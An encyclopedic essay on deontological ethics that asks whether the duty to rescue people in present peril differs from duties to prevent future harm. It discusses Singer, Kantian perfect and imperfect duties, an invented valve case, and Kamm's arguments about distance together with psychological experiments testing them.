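# Rescue from Present Peril and Prevention of Future Threats in Deontological Ethics

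## The drowning child and the question of future dangers

A duty to rescue is a strict duty to save a particular person from serious, present danger when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice. Prevention is action that stops a danger from arising, or from reaching people who are not yet in peril, such as fencing a pond, vaccinating people or building a flood barrier. Outside philosophy, hardly anyone disputes the duty to rescue. Most people also admire prevention, but few think they do wrong every time they pass up a chance to prevent harm. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether anything justifies this difference. The question is most pressing for deontologists, who hold that morality contains duties and permissions that do not depend on producing the best results.

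The modern debate begins with *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, in which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees, and he wanted a principle that covered both the child and the refugees. It holds that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. A milder version requires people to prevent only what is very bad, and only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Singer thought the strong version was correct, which would require people to give until giving more would cause them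 as much suffering as it relieved. Even the mild version, he argued, makes it wrong to buy new clothes to look well dressed when the same money would keep someone from starving.

### One principle for rescue and prevention

Singer's principle is about preventing harm, and rescuing the drowning child is one application of it. He states that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. He says less about time, but he applies the principle to future harms too. Some people objected that saving the refugees would only postpone starvation, because the population would keep growing. Singer replied that, if so, population control was the best way to prevent famine in the long run, and people ought to support that instead. His reasoning still applies, though the worry about population is dated. In a later postscript he complained that some readers thought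 he meant only handing out food. He wrote that agricultural development was usually the better long-term investment, and that aid should be of whatever type works best. On this view, building a drain that keeps next year's flood from a village matters as much as pulling someone from the water, provided that the two avert equal harm at equal sacrifice.

Most deontologists reject that equivalence. Consequentialists start from the value of states of affairs and call a choice right when it brings about more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy man for his organs. Consequentialism requires the killing if it has no other relevant effects. Deontologists instead judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. They forbid the killing no matter how many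 people it would save, and they also hold that people may pursue their own projects when some other choice would do more good.

Singer can accept the prohibition, because his principle already exempts anyone who could prevent the harm only by doing something wrong in itself. He said in the postscript that he had wanted an argument for people who were not utilitarians. He and the deontologists disagree about the permission. John Arthur, an early critic, held that people may give extra weight to their own interests simply because they are theirs. Singer answered that any moral judgement must be impartial, and that the evil of starvation overrides such secondary considerations.

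Deontologists disagree even about the pond. Some think a person's strict duties mainly concern what that person does. On one such view, holding a baby's head under water is killing, while walking past a baby lying face down in a puddle is failing to prevent a death, and any duty to save the baby is not among the strictest unless the passer-by has some special relationship to it. Bernard Gert went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, his moral rules forbid causing harm, and helping is an ideal that binds only people whose job or role demands it. Murphy (2020) points out in *Help and beneficence* that a view this minimal cannot easily account for emergencies in which someone could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice.

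The more common deontological position accepts a duty to save the drowning child but denies that this duty generalises. In Alan Gewirth's version of the case, a strong swimmer named Carr is lying on a deserted beach, with a motorboat and a rope beside him, when Davis shouts for help from deep water. Carr cannot be bothered to help, and Davis drowns. Gewirth holds that Carr had a duty to act because Davis would otherwise suffer a basic harm, and Carr could act without comparable loss to himself. Bauhn (2011) points out in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* that Gewirth's duty rests on the victim's right to basic well-being and arises only when someone's act is necessary to prevent the harm, whereas Singer's arises whenever the act would be sufficient.

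### Reasons, duties and rights

A reason counts in favour of an act, while a duty makes it wrong not to do the act unless something more important conflicts with it. For example, the fact that a concert will be good is a reason to go, but it is not wrong to stay at home. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not wrong to omit, and Singer's contemporaries thought of charity in this way.

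A person can also owe a duty to someone in particular. Bauhn thinks that the child in the pond has a right to the passer-by's help if that help is necessary and the passer-by loses nothing by giving it. If the passer-by walks on, he has wronged the child as well as made a bad choice. By contrast, a man who never gives to charity may have failed in a duty, but no one starving person can say that the money was hers. A demand for help that one person can make on another is a claim, and its strength depends on what the person making it stands to lose.

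Beneficence is the general duty to help others, and those who accept it usually leave the agent some choice about whom to help, when and how much. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* places beneficent acts on a continuum. It begins with weak obligations, such as helping a stranger with a heavy door, runs through the strict obligation to aid an injured person in the next seat after a car accident, and ends with heroic sacrifice that morality does not require. A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Distributive Justice and Beneficence*, draws a sharper distinction between an imperfect duty to contribute substantially to people in need over a lifetime, with discretion over how and when, and a perfect duty of rescue.

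Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, according to the theory's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Only individuals' objections to what they themselves would bear count, so the theory resists adding up many small complaints to outweigh one large one.

### Do people judge differently, and should they?

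Psychologists can study whether people judge rescue and prevention differently, but their findings do not settle the ethical question of whether a difference in duty is defensible.

Philosophers writing about the psychology of rescue mostly report what they take to be common opinion. Pummer's essay for Oxford University Press, *When can you refuse to rescue?*, asks readers to imagine telling a drowning stranger that they already give so much to charity that they refuse the small extra sacrifice of saving his life. Most people, Pummer says, feel that this differs from declining to give more to charity. This is Pummer's impression, unsupported by a survey, though few readers will find it surprising. Bioethicists call a related pattern the rule of rescue, the felt imperative to save identifiable people facing death even when the same resources would save more lives through prevention. Rulli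 and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, treat it as a psychological tendency that other writers have tacitly treated as a moral principle.

Singer borrows an explanation of the common opinion from J. O. Urmson. Societies call conduct a duty when people could not tolerate living together without it. A society needs members who do not kill or steal, but it can survive if they ignore famine abroad. Singer says this may explain the line between duty and charity but does not justify it. He is right, but the social origin of a moral attitude does not show that the attitude is mistaken either.

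### What the pond bundles together

The pond case persuades almost everyone, partly because so many of its features favor rescue. The harm is serious and the sacrifice small. The child is near, will die within minutes, and is a particular person in plain view. Wading in will almost certainly save the child. In the usual version nobody else is there to help, and most people face such an emergency once in a lifetime or never. Other appeals for help share only some of these features, as the table shows. Its last column covers a hypothetical barrier against a storm surge that engineers expect in several decades.

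| Feature | Drowning child | Famine appeal | Vaccination programme | Flood barrier for a distant decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the few who would fall gravely ill | Yes |
| Low cost to each helper | Yes | Yes, for one gift | Yes | Yes, if many share it |
| Nearness | Yes | No | Varies | Varies |
| Imminence | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Known victim | Yes | Not to the donor | No | No; some victims are not yet born |
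| Near-certain success | Yes | Likely | Yes for the programme, no for a single dose | Uncertain |
| Single possible rescuer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rarity | Yes | No | No | No |

The famine column matters most for reading the literature. Starving people are already in peril, so a famine appeal, like the pond, concerns a present danger. The two cases differ in how near the victim is, how visible the victim is, how many others could help and how often one is called on to help. The long debate over Singer's comparison has therefore been about those four features and has had little to do with time. The barrier differs from the pond in at least five respects, so a reader who feels bound to save the child but free to ignore the barrier cannot tell from those two cases which difference is responsible.

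The remedy is to change one feature and hold the others fixed, as far as a story allows. Pummer imagines someone drowning thousands of miles away, out of sight, whom you can save by pressing a button that puts a lifebuoy within reach. Others could help, but you are confident that they will not. It still seems that you must press the button, even if doing so takes significant money or time. So distance and invisibility do not cancel the duty when the danger is present, the rescue is reliable and no one else will help. Pummer then supposes that such emergencies arise every hour for the rest of your life. Each press demands little, but it no longer seems that you must press every time, because the total burden would be enormous. This suggests that rarity matters, at least because it limits how much the duty demands in total. It also shows a limit of the method, because the small burden of each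 rescue and the rarity of rescues matter in combination, and a test that varied only one of them might miss this.

The sacrifice needed to rescue someone can be small or large. Rulli and Millum cite the case of a man who can save a child on a railway line only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he must do so, but few think he would have to accept paralysis to save the child. Bauhn holds that morality can demand limited and temporary losses of basic capacities, such as sight or the use of one's limbs, but not total and permanent ones. An opera singer therefore must not let a man drown for fear of catching a cold.

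Bauhn's best case concerns the number of possible rescuers. You are hurrying to post money that will save ten people from starvation, but only if it goes today, when you pass the drowning child. If you stop, the post office will close before you get there. Bauhn thinks Singer's reasoning implies that you should go on to the post office, and that this is wrong because only you can save the child, whereas somebody else might still send the money. Singer would answer that the mere presence of others does not weaken your duty, since a bystander who sees other people ignoring the child is still just as obliged to save it. He would add that "if everyone gave £5, that would be enough" excuses you from giving more only if everyone does give £5. Bauhn accepts that the duty falls on you if the others will not act.

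Bauhn then changes the case so that only you can save the ten as well, and he concedes that you should now save them. This is a large concession, because the child's nearness and visibility no longer justify saving the child first. Anyone who still feels that the child comes first needs some other reason. But the case does not test whether time matters, since the ten will die without today's post. No version of it compares a child in the water with people whom a danger will reach in thirty years.

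### Two tests for a distinction

A feature that shifts people's judgements when everything else stays fixed belongs in a theory of duty only if it passes two tests. It must matter in itself or track something that does, and the case for it must not rest only on how vividly a danger strikes us.

Singer's treatment of nearness shows how the first test works. He grants that people may once have had good reason to help their own town before India, since they could judge local needs better and meet them more surely. Nearness was then a proxy for knowledge and effectiveness, which do matter. Once relief organisations with observers on the spot could direct aid almost as well as a neighbour could, nearness was no longer a good proxy, so it no longer supported a duty to help the town first.

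Rulli and Millum apply something like the second test to the known victim. They note that people in Calcutta soon grow used to beggars and malnourished children who are nearby and easy to single out, and regard giving to them as charity. They conclude that when bioethicists speak of an identifiable victim, they mean someone whose need is salient, and that salience is a fact about the onlooker's psychology. Salience favours patients with gruesome symptoms or moving stories over others in equal need. However, the test needs the word "only", because most things that matter are also vivid when they happen in front of us. A drowning child would have a strong claim even on a passer-by who felt nothing.

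A defender of the distinction will therefore look for something that the pond's features jointly indicate and that would still apply to a passer-by with no feelings. One candidate is determinacy. At the pond, it is settled who must help whom and by what act, while in the famine, vaccine and barrier cases all of this is open. Kant's division between perfect duties, which require a specific act, and imperfect duties, which leave room for choice, is one way to develop this idea.

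## Strict and loose duties to help in Kantian ethics

Immanuel Kant held that helping others is an imperfect duty, a duty to adopt other people's happiness as an aim. This leaves some choice about how to help, which suits prevention, since a conscientious person may support vaccines one year and flood barriers the next. It suits rescue less well, because a passer-by who sees a child drowning seems to have no such choice. Kant's followers have therefore tried to explain why some acts of helping are compulsory and others are not. A good explanation might also justify treating rescue and prevention differently.

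### Where the duty comes from

Kant asks people to consider whether they could will that everyone acted on their maxim, or personal principle, as if by a law of nature. Some maxims fail this test because they could not work as universal laws, and Kant calls the duty to reject them perfect. If everybody borrowed money on promises they did not mean to keep, for example, nobody would believe such promises. Other maxims could work as universal laws, but nobody could rationally will that they did, and the duty to reject these is imperfect. Kant's example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is a man who is doing well and resolves never to help anyone, though he will not rob or cheat them either. A world in which everyone lived like this is possible, but the man may one day need help, and by willing such a world he would deprive himself of any hope of getting it.

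Formosa and Sticker (2019) point out in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence* that the test rules out only a policy of never helping. Someone whose maxim was to help once in his life could will that everyone did the same, since people in distress would still have some hope. Galvin (2025) observes in *Kant on Imperfect Duties* that few people who decline to help on a particular occasion have a policy of never helping. So the test alone does not condemn a passer-by who leaves the child to drown but helps people on other days. Kant also argues that every person is an end in himself, and that people must therefore further one another's aims as far as they can. This duty is more demanding, but it covers every permissible aim, so it does not single out the child either.

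### How much choice latitude gives

Kant says most about latitude in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He writes that ethical laws prescribe maxims rather than particular actions, so they cannot specify exactly how a person should act or how much he should do. He adds that this latitude only permits a person to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour in general, and does not permit exceptions to the maxim. Scholars disagree about how to reconcile these remarks.

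Thomas Hill reads the latitude in the duty to help widely. *Kant and Overdemandingness I* (Saunders, Slater and Sticker 2024) quotes him describing it as freedom to help or not on a given occasion, as one pleases, provided that one stands ready to help on others. Jens Timmermann reads it narrowly. He holds that a person who can help must do so unless a weightier duty or impossibility prevents it, and that she may choose only the means. She may give to Oxfam or to the German charity Brot für die Welt, for example, but she must give. His reason is that, for Kant, nothing that conflicts with a moral end has any value in that situation.

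Galvin, who defends the wide reading, replies that Timmermann assumes what he needs to prove. If the duty includes freedom to skip some occasions, then skipping one does not conflict with it. Kant writes of "a latitude for doing more or less", which would be an odd way to describe a choice between two charities. Galvin also notes that perfect duties leave a choice of means. A man who owes five dollars may pay in cash or by cheque, but he may not pay only one dollar. If latitude were merely a choice of means, it would not distinguish imperfect duties from perfect ones, as Kant intended it to. These are good arguments, but Galvin has to treat Kant's remark about limiting one duty by another as a mere example, and the word "only" in that remark makes this difficult.

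The dispute affects how much prevention people owe. On Hill's reading, someone with money to spare may buy a concert ticket instead of contributing to a flood barrier, as long as she contributes to such things at other times. On Timmermann's, she must spend the money on the barrier or on something else that duty requires. Neither reading explains why rescuing the drowning child comes first.

### The violinist and the piano mover

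Sticker (2019), in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*, illustrates the difficulty with two cases. A violinist could easily save a child drowning in a pond, but she plays a funeral dirge to practise instead. Kant holds that people have an imperfect duty to develop their talents, and Sticker stipulates that she does not enjoy playing. Another passer-by hurries on to help a friend move a piano into a third-floor flat, though he has not promised to come and would rather stay at home and watch Netflix. Neither puts pleasure before duty. Both do wrong, although the violinist serves an end that Kant says she must have and the piano mover even serves the end of beneficence.

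The narrow reading of latitude does not help here. Saunders and colleagues quote a representative version from Peter Atterton, on which we must do a beneficent act we are able to do unless we perform some other act of a kind that duty prescribes. The violinist and the piano mover both satisfy this principle. Timmermann can avoid this result because he requires the competing duty to be weightier. But then he needs an account of what makes one act weightier than another, and Saunders and colleagues find none in Kant. Kant does not say, for example, whether a modest benefit to one's parents outranks a great benefit to a stranger.

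Brad Hooker, a critic of imperfect duties, had already found a similar problem within beneficence. Suppose two strangers need help, one much more than the other, and you could do much more for the needier one. Hooker objects that if you may pick either one, the duty leaves too much room for arbitrary choice. Or suppose you saved a life this morning and can now save another without any sacrifice. Surely the second rescue is not optional. Hooker aimed these examples at Hill's wide reading, but they apply equally well to prevention. Suppose a donor can pay for a measure that will prevent twenty deaths next year or, at the same price, one that will prevent two. If she chooses to prevent two on a whim, she too has chosen badly, though nobody is yet in danger.

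### A perfect duty to rescue

Violetta Igneski separates rescue from beneficence altogether. In *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), she accepts that we must help both the drowning child and hungry people in distant places, but argues that the duty to rescue is perfect and the duty to aid is imperfect. The child's situation requires a particular act, while distant hunger requires us to adopt the end of helping the needy and act on it in ways we may choose. A rescuer fulfills the first duty completely by pulling the child out. Nobody ever completes the second, though each person can do her share. An attraction of Igneski's view is that it makes rescue strict without making hunger trivial, since she does not claim that rescue is necessarily the stronger or more pressing duty.

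The particular act is compulsory because the situation is determinate, leaving the passer-by at the pond nothing to choose. This explanation competes with those that appeal to distance, and *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (Igneski 2001) replies to Frances Kamm, who gives nearness moral weight of its own. Standing beside a pond usually makes it clear that you are the one who must act and that you must wade in. But a situation can be determinate without nearness. In Pummer's case of a button that releases a lifebuoy thousands of miles away, it is just as clear who must press it.

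Determinacy explains the cases of the violinist and the piano mover. If the child's situation imposes a perfect duty, no opportunity to practise or to move furniture can displace it. Determinacy also explains Hooker's case of the second life, since this morning's rescue discharged only this morning's duty. It explains his case of the two strangers less well, because the situation leaves open which of them to help. Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, describes a starker case. Sean, Vaughn and Bjorn are stranded on separate rocks as the tide rises, and you have time to rescue only two. You clearly must save two, but nobody can say which two. Igneski could answer that the situation still fixes a more general act, that of saving as many as you can. But if that act is definite enough, then the donor choosing between twenty deaths and two also has a definite act to perform, and the distinction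 between perfect and imperfect duties becomes less clear.

### An open valve

A different kind of case tests whether determinacy is a feature of rescue. An engineer on a walking holiday passes a disused gas plant and finds a valve open. She does not work there, did not cause the fault and has promised nobody anything. If the valve stays open, gas will build up through the winter, and next autumn a pipe will burst and kill the six wardens of a mountain refuge below. She knows their names. The refuge is empty until spring, and the wardens are safe at home in other towns. This evening a contractor will fill the valve shaft with concrete, and nobody will be able to reach the valve after that. Nobody else understands the danger, and nobody would believe a warning. She could close the valve in five minutes.

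It is as clear here as at the pond who must act, what she must do and whom she will save. But nobody is in peril, so closing the valve is prevention. It also seems obvious that she must close it. If she practised the violin instead, she would act as wrongly as the woman at the pond. So if determinacy makes a duty strict, some duties of prevention are strict.

Objecting that the wardens are already in peril, because the process that will kill them has begun, does not help anyone who wants to keep rescue and prevention apart. On that view, everyone whom some present process will eventually kill is in peril, including people behind a sea wall that will give way in thirty years, so most prevention would count as rescue.

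A more reasonable objection is that real prevention rarely looks like this. Suppose the engineer has found faults at two hundred plants and can repair only ten, each fault has a small chance of causing an accident, and other engineers could do the work. Most people would give her some latitude in deciding what to do, which probably explains much of the feeling that prevention is optional. But although determinacy usually accompanies rescue, it is not peculiar to it. When a ship is sinking with a dozen boats nearby, it is unclear who should do what to rescue the passengers, whereas the valve case is one of prevention in which this is perfectly clear. People can also make prevention determinate, as when a town appoints one person to check a particular valve every month.

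### Whether circumstances can make a duty strict

Philosophers often say that an imperfect duty becomes perfect when circumstances leave only one thing to do. Hope argues that whether this can happen depends on the criterion used to distinguish the two. He describes a modern liberal criterion on which perfect duties are important, precise and strictly required, while imperfect duties are less important, imprecise and permissive. A situation can convert one kind into the other by that criterion, but not by Kant's own criterion in the *Groundwork*, which depends on whether a world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable. The facts of a particular case, such as the pond, don't affect that. Dunn notes in *Judgment, Latitude, and Kant's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Duties* that the content of an imperfect duty is an end with no type of act attached, so the agent must choose the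 act. The pond case makes that choice easy but doesn't change the duty's content.

Hope also doubts that precision marks a difference in kind between duties. Someone who sees a swimmer in a riptide, with lifeguards close by, knows exactly what to do. The prohibition on murder is simple for most of us, but a new gang member whose leaders have ordered him to kill a rival and are watching him may find it very hard to work out how to obey it. This criticism undermines Igneski's account only if she means "perfect" in Kant's sense. If the word means that a duty requires a specific act, her distinction still holds, and so does the strict duty to close the valve.

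Hope reaches nearly the same verdict about the pond by a different argument. He separates a duty, which is a general principle, from an obligation, which is what the principle requires in a particular situation. A good person can pass over many opportunities to help, because she has other people to help and other duties to fulfil. But if a stranger collapses in front of her and she does not bother to ring for an ambulance, nobody could seriously say that she is committed to helping people in need. Hope credits this thought to Marcia Baron and calls such an obligation essential, even though the duty behind it is imperfect. The engineer who walks away from the valve also fails to meet this standard.

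Hope holds that the stranger still has no right to the call. He argues that you do not wrong Bjorn if you save Sean and Vaughn, so Bjorn had no right to rescue, and he infers that the others had none either. The inference is doubtful because Bjorn might well complain if you had stayed on the beach and saved nobody, even though he cannot complain when you have saved everyone you could. Bauhn, who thinks that the drowning child has a right to help, could say that the right holds only against people who can help without abandoning someone else.

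Alice Pinheiro Walla also keeps rescue within beneficence. In *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015), she argues that perfect duties do not simply trump imperfect ones, but that "latitude shrinks away" in certain circumstances. As Sticker reports her reasoning, to be beneficent is to make other people's happiness your end. If someone is in great need and you could help with little effort or sacrifice, refusing is incompatible with having that end and shows that your commitment was never sincere. Sticker agrees, but says this does not explain the crucial point, which is why refusing to save a life is incompatible with the end when refusing to help with a piano is not. The obvious answer is that the need is much greater. But then the size of the need explains why the duty is strict, and latitude shrinks only as a result.

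A great need may lie in the future. The wardens need nothing from the engineer today, and by the time they do, she will no longer be able to help them. Yet if she left the valve open, it would be hard to believe that she cared about their happiness. Pinheiro Walla also gives prevention a larger part in Kant's theory, though at the level of politics. She concludes that the theory needs just institutions to complement it, because people can more easily be both moral and happy in a well-ordered society. For example, fewer passers-by have to make hard choices at ponds that have lifeguards and fences.

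In *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid* (2011), Karen Stohr divides beneficence into the familiar wide duty to help others achieve their ends and a narrow duty never to be indifferent to them as people who have ends. We therefore do not always have to help, but we must when helping is the only way not to be indifferent. The violinist who plays a dirge for a child she might save breaks the narrow duty, since nobody could do that without being indifferent to the child.

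Hope objects that a world of general indifference is conceivable, so by Kant's criterion even this duty is imperfect. He adds that nobody can avoid being indifferent to most of the people alive. The second objection depends on what indifference is. Stohr (2023), in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty*, defines it as a general failure to respond adequately to the needs, rights or reasonable demands of others. Responding adequately to billions of people need not mean helping each of them. But the definition depends on what counts as adequate. To know whether the piano mover is indifferent to the child, we must already know whether he owed more to the child than to his friend, which was the original question.

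Stohr also finds indifference outside emergencies. She imagines a prosperous community whose members worry about climate change, buy fair-trade goods and give to Oxfam, yet live almost exactly as they would if they did not care. She counts herself among such people. Much of the suffering from climate change lies in the future, so the narrow duty also applies to prevention. Whether people fulfill it depends on whether they care enough, regardless of when the harm will occur.

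### Distress as the ground of the duty

Sticker's own solution begins with why need matters. Kant's argument against the man who never helps works only because the man might find himself in distress. Trivial needs would not support the argument, since a self-reliant person could will that nobody ever helped anyone move a piano. He would lose little and have more time for his own plans. But he could not rationally will that everyone left him to drown. Beneficence is therefore a duty because of concern about distress.

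Sticker argues that whatever grounds a duty should also guide people in applying it. He finds support in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where Kant rejects an order of things in which everyone looks "with complete indifference on the distress of others". Kant introduces that passage as a discussion of how to apply moral principles, but he also uses it to justify them. If Sticker is right, someone who helps a friend with a piano rather than a drowning child has not understood why helping is a duty, and most likely helps his friends because he likes them.

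This proposal explains more than the others do. The violinist should compare what is at stake in each duty. She can practise tomorrow, when it will be too late to save the child. Hooker's needier stranger comes first because his distress is greater. Having saved a life this morning does not excuse a person from saving another. If you were drowning, you would not accept that excuse from a passer-by, so you cannot will a maxim that includes it. Distress does not override everything, however. If rescues came so often that the violinist would lose her talents altogether, Sticker thinks she might sometimes take a break from helping. Kant gave only qualified esteem to a man who died trying to save people from a shipwreck, because the man might have violated a duty to himself.

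The weakest step in the argument is from what grounds a duty to how people should apply it. Sticker admits that others often take this step without defending it, and his own evidence is mainly one short passage. The reasons for having a rule do not always settle particular cases. We have red lights to prevent collisions, but a driver should stop at one even when the road is empty. The rule about red lights is strict, though, and where a duty leaves people to use their judgement, they have little to go on except the reasons behind it.

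Sticker's argument gives no support to ranking rescue above prevention. He translates Kant's word *Noth* as "distress" and takes it to mean a serious need that may or may not be immediate. An emergency, for him, is immediate distress. So his account separates grave needs from trivial ones. It should also cover the wardens, although they are not in distress when the engineer finds the valve. The prosperous man in Kant's example is not in distress either, yet he cannot will a world without help because he foresees that he may need it. If the prospect of future distress is enough to establish the duty, it should also count when people apply it. The engineer could not will that everyone left such valves open, since she might have been one of the wardens.

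One difference remains between the child and most future victims. A passer-by has only one chance to save the child, whereas a town that does not build its flood barrier this year can usually build it next year. This is a good reason to do first what cannot wait, but it does not make the child's life matter more than the lives the barrier would save. The same reason applies equally to the engineer, who must close the valve before evening, and to the town once it can no longer safely put off the barrier.

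### Herman's warning

Barbara Herman, a leading interpreter of Kant, thinks that moral philosophers should not start from rescue cases. In the essay that Sticker cites, she accepts a duty of easy rescue but warns that "a slippery slope threatens". The world contains so many emergencies, she argues, that a theory built on them will eventually treat each person as a "warehouse of potentially distributable skills and possessions", and talents, projects and families will matter very little. She instead separates mutual aid, which meets the needs that people must satisfy to act as rational agents at all, from mere kindness. According to Hope, she also thinks that people can claim mutual aid from one another. He replies that a need does not by itself create a duty to help, since someone who needs food may be able to get it. Either way, the distinction between mutual aid and kindness depends on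 what a need is for, not when it arises, so it does not separate the wardens from the child, who all need to stay alive.

Prevention makes Herman's worry worse. Nearly everyone will face some serious danger eventually, so future dangers far outnumber present emergencies. If each bound us as strictly as the pond, we would have little time for anything else. The problem is eased somewhat because few future dangers are as determinate as the valve, but better forecasting would make more of them determinate. Kantians can also limit the duty to help in other ways. On Sticker's view, the duty to develop one's own talents can limit how often a person must rescue others. Formosa and Sticker argue that beneficence covers the agent's own happiness as well as other people's, so she may give priority to her own ends without being indifferent to anyone else's. Both limits reduce the total a person must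 do for others, but neither is a reason to do less for the wardens than for the child.

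## Nearness and the meeting between rescuer and victim

The passer-by at the pond stands a few steps from the child, while the engineer who finds the open valve never meets the wardens, who are at home in other towns. Kantian accounts of beneficence give that difference no weight of its own, but common opinion does. Most people would think it depraved to ignore someone starving on their doorstep, yet they think it permissible to ignore someone starving abroad. Hartford (2021), in *Fellow Strangers*, calls this the standard view and notes that it has wide consequences. If it is correct, the countries nearest to refugees have the greatest duty to help them, even when richer countries could help more easily. Refugees then have a reason to make dangerous journeys, because arriving strengthens their claim.

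Nearness might also explain why prevention seems less binding than rescue, since people who build defences against future harm are usually far from most of those they protect. But if nearness is only a proxy for something else that matters morally, as Singer thought, that other factor may also be present in prevention.

### Near Alone and Far Alone

The philosopher Frances Kamm constructs equalised cases, pairs of stories meant to differ only in distance. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, quotes a central pair from her book *Intricate Ethics*. In Near Alone, a traveller in a foreign country walks past a pond and sees many children drowning. Nobody else sees them. She can save one child by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that triggers rescue machinery, which will certainly scoop the child out. In Far Alone, only the traveller knows that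 many children are drowning in a distant part of the country. Again she can save one by putting her $500 into a machine that triggers the rescue.

These details rule out several other explanations. Machinery does the lifting in both cases, so the traveller needs no more strength or luck in one than in the other. All the children are strangers to her in a foreign country. Most of them will die whatever she does, so she cannot feel in either case that she has put everything right.

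Kamm judges that the traveller has a strong obligation to pay in Near Alone but not in Far Alone. Besides distance, the cases still differ in that the traveller sees the near children but only knows about the far ones. Kamm grants this, but finds that the judgement persists in versions where the need is equally salient, and concludes that nearness produces it. She distinguishes this claim about proximity from the claim that every extra yard makes a difference.

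Kamm also holds that judgements about cases cannot justify a principle unless some morally significant idea lies behind them. The idea she offers starts from the familiar permission to give one's own interests and projects extra weight. From a human being's perspective, as the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* explains, what is close "looms larger" than what is far away. Kamm suggests that someone who takes advantage of this permission may also acquire a duty to take care of what is associated with her, such as the area near her means, and therefore to look after strangers who get into trouble there.

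Kamm offers this only as a possibility, and it has gaps. What a person cares about most is often far away. A woman working abroad may care most about her family at home and hardly at all about the street where she lodges, yet the duty is supposed to apply on that street. The explanation also gives no special duty to someone who never uses the permission. If a relief worker gives herself no more weight than anyone else, nothing in this account forbids her to walk past the pond to save two people elsewhere.

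Another objection is that nearness is the wrong kind of fact to count in favour of helping. Jonathan Dancy distinguishes considerations that favour an act from those that enable something else to favour it and those that strengthen an existing reason. The child's danger favours wading in, and the passer-by's ability to wade enables the danger to be a reason for her to do so. If asked why she waded in, she would say that the child was drowning, and it would be strange to add, as a second reason, that he was eight yards away. Nor is it clear how nearness could strengthen the reason, since the child has as much to lose wherever she is standing. Nearness could still be an enabling condition, because people can usually help only those they can reach. But then it matters only because it affects reach, and the traveller's reach is as good in Far Alone as in Near Alone.

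Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, argues that philosophers have described the problem of distance too narrowly. They ask whether people owe more to strangers who are near them, but an agent can also be near to or far from things other than the stranger in need. Someone may, for example, control a rescue device that is close to a victim thousands of miles away. The engineer is far from the wardens, but she is beside the valve that threatens them and not far from the refuge where they would die. She may therefore be near in a morally relevant sense, so Kamm's view of distance, even if correct, does not neatly separate rescue from prevention.

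### Experiments on distance

Kamm's argument begins with a claim about what causes people's judgements, and psychologists can test such a claim. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann of the University of Göttingen did so in a series of experiments, published in 2013, that included Near Alone and Far Alone. According to *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, they found that people might feel slightly more obligated in Near Alone, but they traced the difference to how directly the victim's suffering impinges on the agent, which they call informational directness. When directness was held constant, distance had no effect on how people rated the obligation, although the design had considerable statistical power to detect one. They also observed that earlier studies had mixed distance up with other factors, including how effective the help would be, whether the helper had to travel and whether the victim belonged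 to the helper's group.

Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments*, tested Kamm's wider question about means by asking whether people judge an agent more obligated when her means of helping are near the victim. They concluded that such nearness matters only as a sign that the help will be effective or that the agent is involved.

According to the teaching notes, Singer and Kamm were both wrong about why people judge as they do. The criticism is a bigger problem for Kamm, who treats people's judgements as evidence that distance matters and so needs those judgements to depend on distance. Singer's principle gives distance no weight, so if people ignore distance when other things are equal, they agree with him. He would only need another explanation for their neglect of the famine.

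An experiment that finds no effect cannot rule out a small one, and Kamm could stand by her own considered judgement whatever others report. But the gap between her two cases was slight to begin with. Pummer's lifebuoy button closely resembles Far Alone, and he thinks you must press it. Only a strong theory could justify resting the difference between duty and charity on an intuition this weak, and Kamm offers only a tentative one.

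Later studies address the question with designs that differ from the Göttingen one. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, asked 406 adults and children aged five to nine in the United States about pairs of strangers who were near to or far from each other. Children of about six were more inclined than eight-year-olds and adults to think that strangers must help one another, and they took distance into account less. Adults may care about distance itself, or they may assume that strangers who are far apart can do little for each other. Older children know more about what distance prevents, so the age trend fits the second explanation. It fits equally well with the idea that children learn a convention from adults.

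Distance may also affect how people respond to harming. PsyPost's *physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 46 people faced dilemmas that always involved pulling a lever and differed only in the visual distance to the victim. Yet, as Kamm notes, people do not think the duty not to harm strangers is stronger towards those nearby. If seeing a victim close up changes what people choose in such cases, that shows how they feel about the act and gives no evidence that their duty has changed.

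### Conspicuous need

Informational directness resembles conspicuousness, a factor that the philosopher Peter Unger had already identified in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his examples, a driver comes upon a wounded man at the intersection of two desolate roads. Helping him will soak the fine upholstery of a vintage car with blood, and restoring it will be expensive. Almost everyone thinks that the driver must help. Hartford contrasts this with an email asking for $50 that will save a child in Yemen, which most people feel free to delete. Unger's explanation is that the wounded man's need is conspicuous and the child's is not. He thinks that conspicuousness has a strong psychological effect but no moral weight, since a person's life is no less worth saving when their distress is less compelling to see.

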